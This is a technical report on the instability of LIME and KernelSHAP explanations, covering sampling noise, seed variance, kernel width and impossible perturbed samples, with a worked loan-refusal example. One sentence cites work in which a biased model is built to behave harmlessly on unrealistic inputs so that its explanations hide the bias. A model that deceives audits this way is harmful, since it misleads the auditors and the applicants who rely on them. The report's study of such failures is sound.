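# Instability and manipulation of local surrogate explanations, and the effect of choosing the explanatory variables

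## How a local surrogate explanation is made

A local surrogate explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. A program sends the model many altered copies of one input, fits a much simpler model to the answers, and reports the simpler model's coefficients as the reasons for the original answer. The model being explained is called the black-box model because the program only sends it inputs and reads its outputs. It could be a neural network, a thousand decision trees, or a vendor's service whose code is private. The simpler model is the local surrogate, "local" because it has to imitate the black-box model only near the original input.

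The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original by January 2025. A second method, KernelSHAP, appeared in 2017 and fits a similar surrogate with different weights. In both methods, the analyst makes choices that the black-box model does not determine, such as how many altered copies to make and which variables the explanation may use, and these choices can change the reasons given for the same prediction.

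### One loan applicant

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.5. For one applicant, the model's four inputs are a debt ratio of 41% (monthly debt payments as a share of income), 14 months in the current job, an income of 38,000 and a nine-year credit record. The model estimates the risk at 0.70, so the bank refuses the loan.

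Suppose the model uses a simple rule, so that we can check the explanation against it. Risk starts at 0.20. It rises by 0.25 if the debt ratio is in the top quarter of the bank's past customers (above 35%), by 0.15 if time in the job is in the bottom quarter (under 18 months), and by a further 0.10 if both hold. Income and credit record make no difference. LIME has no access to this rule and uses only the model's outputs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) sets out the default procedure for tables of numbers, based on the public code, and the description below follows it.

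LIME first defines the explanatory variables, which are the quantities that can appear as reasons in the explanation and may differ from the model's inputs. For a numerical column, LIME splits the training data at its quartiles into four bins, then replaces the column with a yes-or-no variable for whether a value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. If the top bin starts at 35%, for example, "debt ratio = 41%" becomes "debt ratio above 35%". The form in which a variable enters the explanation, here a bin, is called its representation.

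LIME then generates the perturbed samples, which are altered copies of the applicant. For each sample, it picks one of the four bins at random in each column, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. Because it treats the columns separately, any correlation between them disappears. For example, a table with columns for age and years in work would yield 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The draw also ignores the applicant's exact figures, so two people who fall in the same bin in every column get the same sampling scheme.

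LIME sends all the perturbed samples, 5,000 by default, to the black-box model and records the predicted risks. It then gives each sample a weight that falls with distance from the applicant:

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

D is the distance and ν is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight drops. With yes-or-no variables, D² is the number of columns in which the sample falls outside the applicant's bin. The default width for four columns is 0.75 × √4 = 1.5, which gives the following.

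| Columns outside the applicant's bin | Expected samples out of 5,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 234 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1,055 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2,109 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1,582 | 0.41 |

Papers write this kernel differently. Ribeiro and colleagues and Knab and colleagues leave out the 2. At a width of 1.5, that would cut the weight in the bottom row from 0.41 to 0.17, so the same width may give different weights in different papers. Sources differ less on the default width. The documentation gives 0.75·√d for d columns, while Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), which would be 1.73 here.

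Suppose the bank wants to show the applicant two reasons. LIME has to select two of the four variables before the final fit, and on this model it would, with enough samples, select debt ratio and time in the job. Then it fits a weighted linear regression of the predicted risks on those two variables. Each coefficient comes out as the weighted average risk among samples inside the applicant's bin minus the weighted average among samples outside it. About 29% of the total weight lies inside the applicant's bin on any given column (0.25 ÷ 0.85), so the extra 0.10 for having both problems gets into each coefficient only in part:

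- debt ratio above 35%: 0.25 + 0.29 × 0.10 ≈ 0.28
- under 18 months in the job: 0.15 + 0.29 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18

Those two numbers are the explanation. Each is an attribution, the number an explanation assigns to one explanatory variable. The coefficients approach these values as the number of samples grows, so an actual run would give numbers near them. If LIME had kept income and credit record, their coefficients would have approached zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for any column the black-box model ignores.

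The surrogate's intercept is 0.19, so it predicts 0.19 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.65 for the applicant, while the black-box model returned 0.70. A sum of two separate effects cannot reproduce a rule with an interaction, and LIME does not require the surrogate to match the black-box model at the point being explained.

### The objective

In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that minimises

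L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black-box model, z is a perturbed sample in the form the model accepts, z′ is the same sample as a string of ones and zeros, and πₓ(z) is its weight. L is a weighted squared error, and Ω penalizes complexity. In the 2016 paper, Ω is zero for up to K variables and infinite beyond that, which limits the explanation to K variables. Solving that problem exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K variables with the lasso (a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) and then refit by least squares.

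The current software uses other selection rules by default and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 samples and the usual kernel widths, the penalty has little effect, and Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the results from those of ordinary least squares. The penalty starts to matter when the kernel is narrow and the total weight of the samples is small.

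### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP divides the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Calculating this directly requires evaluating every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear regression over the subsets gives the same values with the right weights.

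A perturbed sample in KernelSHAP is a subset. Features in the subset keep the applicant's values, and the others take values from the background data, a set of reference rows that the analyst supplies. The black-box model's output, averaged over those rows, is what the regression has to fit. With M features, of which s keep the applicant's values, the weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

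where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For four features the weight is 0.25 when one or three are kept and 0.125 when two are. LIME's kernel favours samples that resemble the applicant, whereas this one gives a subset with a single feature kept as much weight as a subset with a single feature missing. At s = 0 and s = M the formula is infinite. KernelSHAP handles those two cases as fixed constraints: the surrogate must return the average prediction when no feature is kept and the exact prediction when all of them are. It follows that the attributions always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

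For the refused applicant, suppose the background data are past customers, with a quarter of them in each bin and no relationship between debt ratio and job tenure. Their average predicted risk is 0.306. The applicant's is 0.394 higher, and this difference is divided among the variables. Adding the debt ratio before job tenure raises the prediction by 0.206, and adding it afterwards raises it by 0.263, so its attribution is the mean of the two, 0.234. Job tenure gets 0.159 by the same calculation, and income and credit record get zero.

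Both methods rank debt ratio first, but 0.28 and 0.234 measure different things. LIME's number compares samples inside a bin with samples outside it. KernelSHAP's number is a share of a fixed total, which depends on the background data. If one model borrower with low debt and a long-held job replaces the past customers, the attributions become 0.30 and 0.20 for the same applicant and the same black-box model. In the mathematical survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that every method of this type defines what it means for a feature to be absent, or which neighbourhood counts as local, and that the numbers have meaning only relative to that choice. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choice of kernel and penalty heuristic, and they point out that the resulting surrogate need not match the prediction it explains, as with the 0.65 above. Their constraint corrects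 the mismatch at the applicant but does not make a linear surrogate accurate anywhere else.

KernelSHAP can evaluate every subset of four features because there are only sixteen. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, which is more than the default budget covers, so the method has to sample. The SHAP documentation gives that budget as 2,048 model evaluations plus two per feature, or 2,108 for thirty features. Since version 0.47.0, the software also keeps only ten features by default.

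### Text and images

For text, the explanatory variables are the distinct words of the document. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the sampling as randomly choosing how many words to remove, then which ones, and deleting every occurrence of each. The distance is the cosine distance between the string of ones and zeros and a string of all ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the weight therefore depends only on how many words are missing, not on which ones. In a review with 20 distinct words, a copy missing any five has a weight of 0.87 at the default width, and a copy missing any fifteen has a weight of 0.14.

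For images, a segmentation algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar pixels called superpixels. Each superpixel is an explanatory variable, and a perturbed sample is the picture with some superpixels blanked out. By default, LIME segments with an algorithm called quickshift and fills each blanked superpixel with its own mean colour, according to *Inpainting Insights* (2026). In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) instead painted the missing regions of scanned documents black. The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

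### What the user sets, or accepts

The LIME documentation lists these defaults. An analyst who runs the software without touching them has still chosen every one.

| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of perturbed samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Explanatory variables | quartile bins (deciles, entropy-based bins or raw numbers on request) | distinct words (or words by position) | segments, from a segmentation function the user can replace |
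| Selection method | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Maximum number of features | 10 | 10 | 100,000 in the fit, 5 in the standard picture |
| Surrogate | ridge regression | ridge regression | ridge regression |
| Random seed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed |

The text width looks a hundred times larger than the image width only because the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100. With "automatic" selection, the software adds variables one at a time when the user requests up to six features. For more than six, it fits all the variables once and keeps those with the largest weights. Requesting seven features instead of six therefore changes the selection algorithm as well as the length of the list.

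### Local fidelity and stability

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model's outputs in the neighbourhood. The usual measure is a weighted R², which is one minus the surrogate's weighted squared error divided by the weighted variance of the black-box outputs. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the black-box model exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. LIME returns an R² score with each explanation. For the loan applicant it would be about 0.98, even though the surrogate is off by 0.05 at the applicant, because nearly all the samples that count towards the score lie away from the applicant.

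A surrogate can fit less well near the point it explains than it does on average across the neighbourhood. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network and scored them on fresh samples. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the points, where only 4.3% of the samples fell. Burger chose hard points and applied no distance weighting in these fits, so the size of these errors is specific to that set-up. However, any average over a neighbourhood can mask a larger error in a small part of it.

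Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. It is separate from fidelity, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other. On census data, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people, then explained them again using a second set of samples from the same pool. The surrogate's error on held-out people was 0.00642 both times, but the top-ranked feature changed in 8% of cases. Telnoff and colleagues compared segmentation algorithms and found that explanations built on SLIC agreed far better from run to run than those built on quickshift (a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.43) but had lower fidelity (an R² of 0.22 against 0.39).

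"Stability" is also used loosely in this literature. Knab and colleagues use it to cover changes in the input, in the sampling, across repeated runs and even in the underlying model. These four kinds of change need separate names because they require different responses.

Changing the random seed alters only which samples LIME draws. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the word "stability" only for consistency across these redraws, and measure it as the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of one input. The variation that redrawing causes is the seed-noise floor, and any other effect must be compared with it. When Burger shuffled columns within the sampled neighbourhood, which breaks the links between features, the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% from redrawing alone.

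Changing a setting, such as the kernel width or the background data, alters how the method treats the variables but keeps the variables the same. Changing the representation, for instance by moving the edges of the bins or redrawing the segments, alters the variables themselves. Telnoff and colleagues argue that a new segmentation changes the explanation problem, and if so, two explanations can disagree without either being a mistake. In practice, a new seed can also change the representation. LIME for images has a separate seed for the segmentation algorithm, which it picks at random if the user does not, so simply rerunning it may alter the segments as well as the samples.

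Whether slightly different inputs get similar explanations is a separate question. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call this property regularity and compare each explanation with those of the nearest real data points. Sarpong and Commey express it as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the attributions may change per unit of change in the input. Binned LIME does badly on this condition because a debt ratio can rise from 36% to 60% without affecting the sampling or the bins, while crossing 35% can change the explanation abruptly. This report sets the question aside from here on because the black-box model may treat a second applicant differently, so that person may really have different reasons. When only the seed, setting or representation changes, the applicant, the model and the 0.70 all stay the same.

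## Random sampling and why repeated runs differ

If the bank runs LIME twice on the refused applicant without changing anything, the two explanations will differ slightly. This is because each run draws its own random set of 5,000 perturbed samples and fits its regression to them.

How much runs differ depends on how much of the black-box model's behaviour the surrogate fails to reproduce. If the bank's rule only added one amount for high debt and another for a short time in the job, a least-squares surrogate would fit every sample perfectly, and every run would return the same two coefficients. But the rule also adds an extra 0.10 for having both problems. The surrogate has to spread this amount across its two coefficients, and the best split shifts slightly with the mix of samples in each run.

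The effect is small for this applicant. With 5,000 samples, the debt-ratio coefficient of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.001, which is the typical distance between one run's coefficient and the value that unlimited samples would give. If the explanation could include only the debt ratio, it would also leave the effect of job tenure unexplained, and the standard error would rise to about 0.004.

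Explanations vary more between runs when the black-box model is less regular. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber explained the average row of a Boston house-price table 100 times and found that the coefficients varied far more when the model was a decision tree than when it was a linear regression. For a model shaped like a sine wave, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave completely different surrogate lines. The difference became negligible when Gruber increased the number of samples.

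### How fast the noise shrinks

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the rate. They assumed a linear black-box model and samples from a normal distribution, and proved that, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖β̂ − β‖ ≲ C · √(log(1/η) / n)

Here β̂ is the list of coefficients from one run, β is the list that unlimited samples would give, and n is the number of samples. C grows with the steepness of the model, and the ≲ sign omits further constants that depend on the number of columns and on the bins. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg proved the same rate for any black-box model with bounded outputs, using LIME's default weights but no ridge penalty.

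The error therefore shrinks as 1/√n. A coefficient with a standard error of 0.02 at 5,000 samples would have one of 0.01 at 20,000 and 0.002 at 500,000. Reducing the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many calls to the black-box model. At a thousandth of a second per call, one explanation would take more than eight minutes instead of five seconds.

The theorem gives a rate but not a practical sample size. For the loan applicant, its formula requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ samples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the coefficients are within 0.02 of their limits. Yet 5,000 samples are ample, since they give a standard error of 0.001. In practice, the only way to find out how noisy an explanation is would be to run it several times. Garreau and von Luxburg did this for a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 features. In 20 runs of 1,000 samples each, the coefficients clustered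 around the values their theory predicted. They concluded that, given enough samples, the explanation will not jump from one feature to another. The number needed depends on the model and the settings, and a narrow kernel raises it because few samples then carry much weight.

### The seed-noise floor

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) gives a simple way to measure the seed-noise floor, the variation that comes from changing only the seed. The method is to explain the same input under several seeds and record how far the attribution moves between each pair of runs. The median movement is the typical noise, and Patel counts a change as large only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these movements. Five seeds give ten pairs for each input, so the method needs only a few extra runs.

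Both runs contain sampling error, so on average they differ from each other by more than either differs from the limit. If the standard error is 0.02, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or 0.028. With normally distributed errors, half of all pairs would differ by more than 0.019, and one pair in twenty by more than 0.055. An analyst who changes a setting and reruns LIME once with a new seed might see a coefficient move by 0.03, but almost three in ten reruns would move it at least that far with the setting unchanged.

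If the analyst uses the same seed before and after changing a setting, both runs use the same random draws and much of the noise cancels out. An effect can therefore be smaller than the floor and still be real. Patel compared settings at a shared seed but measured the floor across different seeds, and so reads an effect below the floor as small compared with the variation between reruns, not as absent.

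The floor also depends on the number of samples, so a floor measured with 5,000 samples does not apply to a run with 20,000. With KernelSHAP, a rerun may redraw the background data as well as the subsets of features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats background sampling as a separate source of variation and measures it while holding the trained model fixed. To measure only the noise that comes from sampling subsets, an analyst has to use the same background rows in every run.

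### An early study of repeated runs

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, identified three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draw of samples around an input, the user's choice of parameters such as the number of samples and their spread, and differences between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look. Only the random draw contributes to the seed-noise floor.

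For their main test, they generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and counted how often each feature appeared among the top three. The top three features differed between runs. LIME also tended to select the three features the tree used to divide the data, and in some regions it mostly missed the ones that determined the label there.

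Those misses are weaker evidence than the variation between runs, because the forest may have learned something other than the rule behind the data, and LIME could then have described the forest correctly. That doubt does not apply to the variation between runs, since every run explained the same forest at the same point.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a text classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about electronics from those about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME repeatedly selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another, it selected mostly words unrelated to either subject.

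Zhang and colleagues got their most stable result on tabular data from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the real model, so they trained a random forest to imitate its scores. For two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age over 50 runs. They called these explanations trustworthy, partly because the runs agreed. Agreement alone seems to me too weak to support that conclusion, because it shows only that sampling noise was low for two people.

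### Measurements from 2026

*Inpainting Insights* measures how well repeated LIME runs agree, using ten explanations for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The superpixels stay the same, but each run draws new perturbed samples. It uses Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement. The average W is 0.889, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across images. For ten runs, this corresponds to a mean rank correlation of about 0.88 between any two runs.

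The score covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, where the signal is strongest. The runs also shared one segmentation, whereas simply rerunning the software may redraw the superpixels too. Both choices probably make the measured agreement higher than a user would see.

Patel's figures come from a random forest that predicts income from 12 columns of census data. Over 120 people, the median rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, with 5,000 samples per run and LIME's binning switched off. The coefficient for age typically moved by 0.0022, or 0.4% of the total attribution. (KernelSHAP was less noisy in the same study.)

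| Data | Variables ranked | Rank correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Census records (Patel) | all 12 columns | 0.944 (median) |
| Photographs (*Inpainting Insights*) | 10 strongest superpixels | about 0.88 (converted from W) |
| Scanned documents (Telnoff and colleagues) | 16 squares of a 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |
| Scanned documents | boxes around text | 0.933 |
| Scanned documents | text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 |
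| Scanned documents | quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |

The 4 × 4 grid is the easy case because LIME has only 16 coefficients to estimate, and each square covers enough of the page for its removal to have a clear effect. When Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000, agreement rose with the sample size under every segmentation, but more slowly when there were more segments. The finer grids in the table show the same pattern. Large squares can produce high agreement, but the explanation is less detailed because LIME can't show which part of a square mattered.

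Gruber found no clear link between noise and the number of columns, but tested only small tables, with at most 12 columns in the house-price data. A scanned page can have far more segments. Gruber's explanation is that the shape of the black-box model matters more than the number of columns. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) describe LIME's explanations of a power-fault detector as very consistent over repeated runs, and similarly attribute this to the detector's smooth, nearly linear behaviour. The detector has only six inputs, which may also have helped.

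Sampling noise can disappear when the sample is large enough. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. On the customer-churn and diabetes data, SHAP's sample was so large that it returned the same attributions every time, to decimal precision. LIME's attributions still varied on both datasets.

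### Samples that describe nobody

Perturbed samples have a second weakness, which drawing more of them does not fix. LIME draws each column separately, so it sends the black-box model combinations of values that never occur. In Patel's example, a table stores occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, one per job. Perturbing those columns independently creates records of people with two occupations and people with none.

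The user can prevent this by declaring occupation as a single categorical variable, so that LIME draws one whole category at a time. But LIME still draws the occupation independently of age and education. KernelSHAP has the same problem when it fills in values from a background row. Patel notes that either method can produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

Samples that match no real person can affect an explanation. Suppose a model uses only age and years in work, and gives every real applicant a risk of 0.10. It would return 0.90 for anyone in both the youngest quarter of customers and the quarter with the longest work history, but no such person exists. One in sixteen of LIME's samples will fit that description. For a young applicant with a short work history, LIME at its default width would report about +0.18 for being young and −0.09 for the short work history, even though neither makes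 any difference among real applicants. With 500,000 samples, LIME would report the same two numbers more precisely. The convergence theorems guarantee that the coefficients settle, but on an average over LIME's samples, including the impossible ones.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. An engineer testing the model may want to know about the 0.90, because the model does behave that way, but the applicant has no use for it. It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. Gruber warns that impossible samples near the explained point could distort a surrogate that appears to fit well, but did not come across a case of this and suggests that most common models behave smoothly where data are scarce. That does not protect against a model built to deceive. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs makes its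 LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

For photographs, the unrealistic samples are pictures with flat patches of colour. *Inpainting Insights* measures how far samples depart from real photographs with the Fréchet Inception Distance, where a lower score means a closer match. LIME's usual samples scored 30.5. Using a modern image-filling model to replace the flat patches with plausible scenery lowered the score to 6.7, but agreement between runs also fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852. A likely reason is that the scenery in one patch depends on which other superpixels are missing, whereas a flat patch always looks the same.

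### Fixing the seed

With a fixed seed, the software draws the same samples every time and returns the same explanation. This lets an auditor reproduce the result exactly, but it does not make the result more accurate. If the limiting value is 0.28 and the standard error is 0.02, one seed might give 0.30 on every run and another 0.26, and neither output would show how far it was from 0.28. An analyst who preferred 0.30 could also try several seeds and report a run that gave it.

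Averaging over seeds reduces the error. The average of ten runs of 5,000 samples is about as precise as one run of 50,000, and the separate runs also show the spread. Both approaches still include unrealistic samples, because the sampling scheme produces them under every seed.

A useless explanation can be perfectly repeatable. Patel points out that an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get the top score on their own stability measure. Some legitimate methods also have no sampling noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, had zero variance over ten runs on the same input. KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007, while the variance between different models was 0.145, so a fixed seed would have removed only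 a small part of the disagreement.

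## Kernel width and the meaning of local

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values. Those values depend partly on the kernel width, which sets how far from the explained input the surrogate has to match the black-box model. Two analysts who choose different widths are approximating the model over different regions, so they can get coefficients with opposite signs for the same prediction.

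### One curve, two correct slopes

Suppose a black-box model has one input and computes f(x) = x³ − 3x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. With binning switched off, LIME treats x as a plain number and fits a straight line as the surrogate. The curve slopes down at zero, with a gradient of −3, but slopes up below −1 and above 1.

LIME draws values of x from a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and gives each one the weight exp(−x²/2ν²). Multiplying the two bell curves gives a narrower bell curve with standard deviation s, where

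1/s² = 1/τ² + 1/ν²

The weighted fit therefore gives the same line as an unweighted fit to samples with spread s. Its slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². For this distribution the average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so the slope is

(3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3

The table uses τ = 2. Its last column adds LIME's default ridge penalty, for a run of 5,000 samples and ignoring sampling noise.

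| Kernel width ν | Spread s | Slope | Weighted R² | Slope with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.99 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.97 | 1.00 | −2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | −2.29 | 0.94 | −2.29 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.60 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| 1.155 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | +3.00 | 0.27 | +3.00 |
| no weighting | 2.00 | +9.00 | 0.46 | +9.00 |

A width of 0.5 gives a slope of −2.29 and a width of 2 gives +3. Each is the slope of the best-fitting line for its neighbourhood. The negative slope describes how the output changes if x rises a little from zero, while the positive slope describes how the output differs between low and high values of x across a wider range. The +3 would badly mislead someone who can only change x slightly.

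The expression 3s² − 3 is also the curve's average gradient, weighted by a normal distribution of spread s, so the width affects how much of the curve goes into the average. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make the same connection for SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. But a width means little without the sampling distribution, because a width of 2 would give a slope of −0.60 if the samples had a spread of 1 instead of 2.

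The sign change also occurs in actual runs. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on data with a sine-like pattern and explained one prediction at several widths. The slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 at a width of 2, where the line followed the overall trend.

In another of Kopper's simulations, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect above it. LIME recovered these local slopes only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Larger widths pulled the coefficient towards 2.5, the average over the whole range, so LIME would report an effect for points above the threshold, where the feature has none. Below 0.1, the coefficients varied greatly from run to run. When the black-box model was linear, LIME recovered the right coefficients at every width except the very smallest.

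### When the kernel is too narrow

Without a penalty, the slope in the cubic example approaches −3 as the kernel narrows. Ridge regression, however, adds the squared slope to the error it minimises. At a width of 0.05, the 5,000 samples have a total weight of only 125, nearly all of it on samples so close to zero that f hardly varies among them. A flat line would add only 2.8 to the weighted squared error, whereas a slope of −2.99 would add 9.0 in penalty. The sum of error and penalty is smallest at a slope of −0.71, which understates the local effect by about three quarters.

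More columns make this worse, because a sample has to be close in all of them to keep its weight. At a width of 0.5, the total weight of 5,000 samples falls from about 1,200 with one column like this one to 0.0035 with ten. To prevent this, the width has to grow with the number of columns, as LIME's default does.

Tan and colleagues traced LIME's instability on photographs to such tiny weights. They used a width of 0.25 and measured distance by the number of superpixels missing. In a picture with 20 superpixels, a copy that lacks half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy that lacks only one gets about 10⁻⁷, and the chance of drawing a copy with at most one missing is about 2 in 100,000. Almost every sample therefore has a negligible weight, so the penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The ranking of superpixels then depends on differences between near-zero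 coefficients.

In the paper's opening example, two explanations of the same image, generated with different random seeds, had a Jaccard index below 0.4, even though each used 16,384 samples. The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the index for the top 20 superpixels was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists of 20 had about eleven or twelve superpixels in common. The surrogate's R² was close to zero.

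In this experiment, Tan and colleagues used LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, but replaced the default cosine distance with Euclidean distance. Under cosine distance, a copy missing half its superpixels would have a weight of about 0.50. Their diagnosis is right for a kernel that is too narrow for its distance measure, but the experiment does not show that LIME has this problem with its default settings. This difference in settings may partly explain why *Inpainting Insights* found much better agreement between runs on photographs.

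Removing the penalty is an obvious response. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that LIME never needed one, because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and a black-box model's outputs contain no noise. Tan and colleagues tried this and found only a modest gain in stability. With so few samples carrying weight, the regression has too little information to separate the superpixels, whether or not it has a penalty. Dropping the distance weights helped more, but then the neighbourhood is every sample LIME draws. (Their own method draws samples close to the input in the first place.)

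A narrow kernel also cannot bring LIME's samples closer to the original image. LIME either keeps a superpixel or removes it entirely, so even the nearest altered image is missing a whole superpixel. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's ImageNet samples typically lay at a distance from the original image of about 0.7 times the length of that image's pixel vector.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found similar failures on tabular data in *S-LIME*. They explained a random forest trained on wine data, without binning and with four features in each explanation. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the wine being explained. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, R² did not exceed 0.6 at any width.

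Zero coefficients can come from the model being explained as well as from the penalty. A random forest's output is a set of flat steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A small enough neighbourhood lies on one step, and the correct local explanation there is that no variable has an effect. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that their modified method also returns zeros for such models at narrow widths, and they suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation. An explanation of a tree-based model therefore has to cover more than the immediate surroundings to show any effect.

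### Can a change of width erase a feature?

The two theoretical papers by Garreau and von Luxburg seem to disagree on this. Both study LIME with bins and a linear black-box model. *Explaining the Explainer* proved that a particular width can reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero. Its example was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further columns that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two active features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not.

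When f is linear, a binned coefficient is the feature's slope multiplied by a difference: the weighted average of the feature inside the explained bin minus the weighted average outside it. In this analysis the weights depend on the actual distance from the explained value, so changing the width moves both averages. They coincide when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin, which happens at

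ν² = σ² · (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

Here ξ is the explained value, m is the middle of its bin, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the samples. The formula gives a usable width only if m lies between μ and ξ. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67. If the explained value is 0.45, the feature disappears from the explanation at a width of about 0.58, however steeply the model depends on it.

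The default LIME software, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses, weights a sample only by the number of columns in which it falls outside the explained point's bin. Each such column reduces the sample's weight by the same factor, whether the sample lies just over the bin's edge or at the far end of the range. For a given column, this factor cancels when LIME averages over the samples outside the bin, so neither that average nor the average over the samples inside depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that, for a linear model, the width does not affect the size of the coefficients.

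They tentatively attribute the difference between their results to the 2020 paper's use of a single mean and variance for all the bins of a column. But the later formula allows that case too and still contains no width, so the distance measure looks like the better explanation. The vanishing feature is therefore a risk for software that combines bins with raw distances, and not for LIME's default tables. (Default LIME can still lose a feature through the number of bins.)

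The cancellation applies to any model that adds up separate effects of its columns, even if those effects are curved. With binning on, the cubic function above would get the same coefficient at every width. In binned LIME, the width changes how much of an interaction goes into each coefficient. For the refused loan applicant, narrowing the width from the default to 0.5 raises that share from 29% to 71%. Before the penalty, the coefficients move from 0.28 and 0.18 to 0.32 and 0.22. Debt ratio ranks first at every width.

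With a different interaction, changing the kernel width could reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose a short time in the job lowered the risk by 0.05 on its own but added 0.10 when debt was also high. Its coefficient would be −0.02 at the default width and +0.02 at a width of 0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal in a kernel regression trained on wine data. They call it worrying because the same feature would appear to help at one width and hurt at another.

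They also write that every coefficient goes to zero as the width does, but this cannot be true of the unpenalised fit they analyse, because the coefficients they derive for a linear model do not depend on the width. Their experiments kept the default penalty, which would shrink the coefficients to zero as the kernel narrows. For the loan applicant, an unpenalised fit with a very narrow kernel would give coefficients of 0.35 and 0.25, the full effect of leaving one bin while staying in the others. With the penalty, 5,000 samples and a width of 0.25, they would be about 0.007 and 0.005.

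### OptiLIME's search

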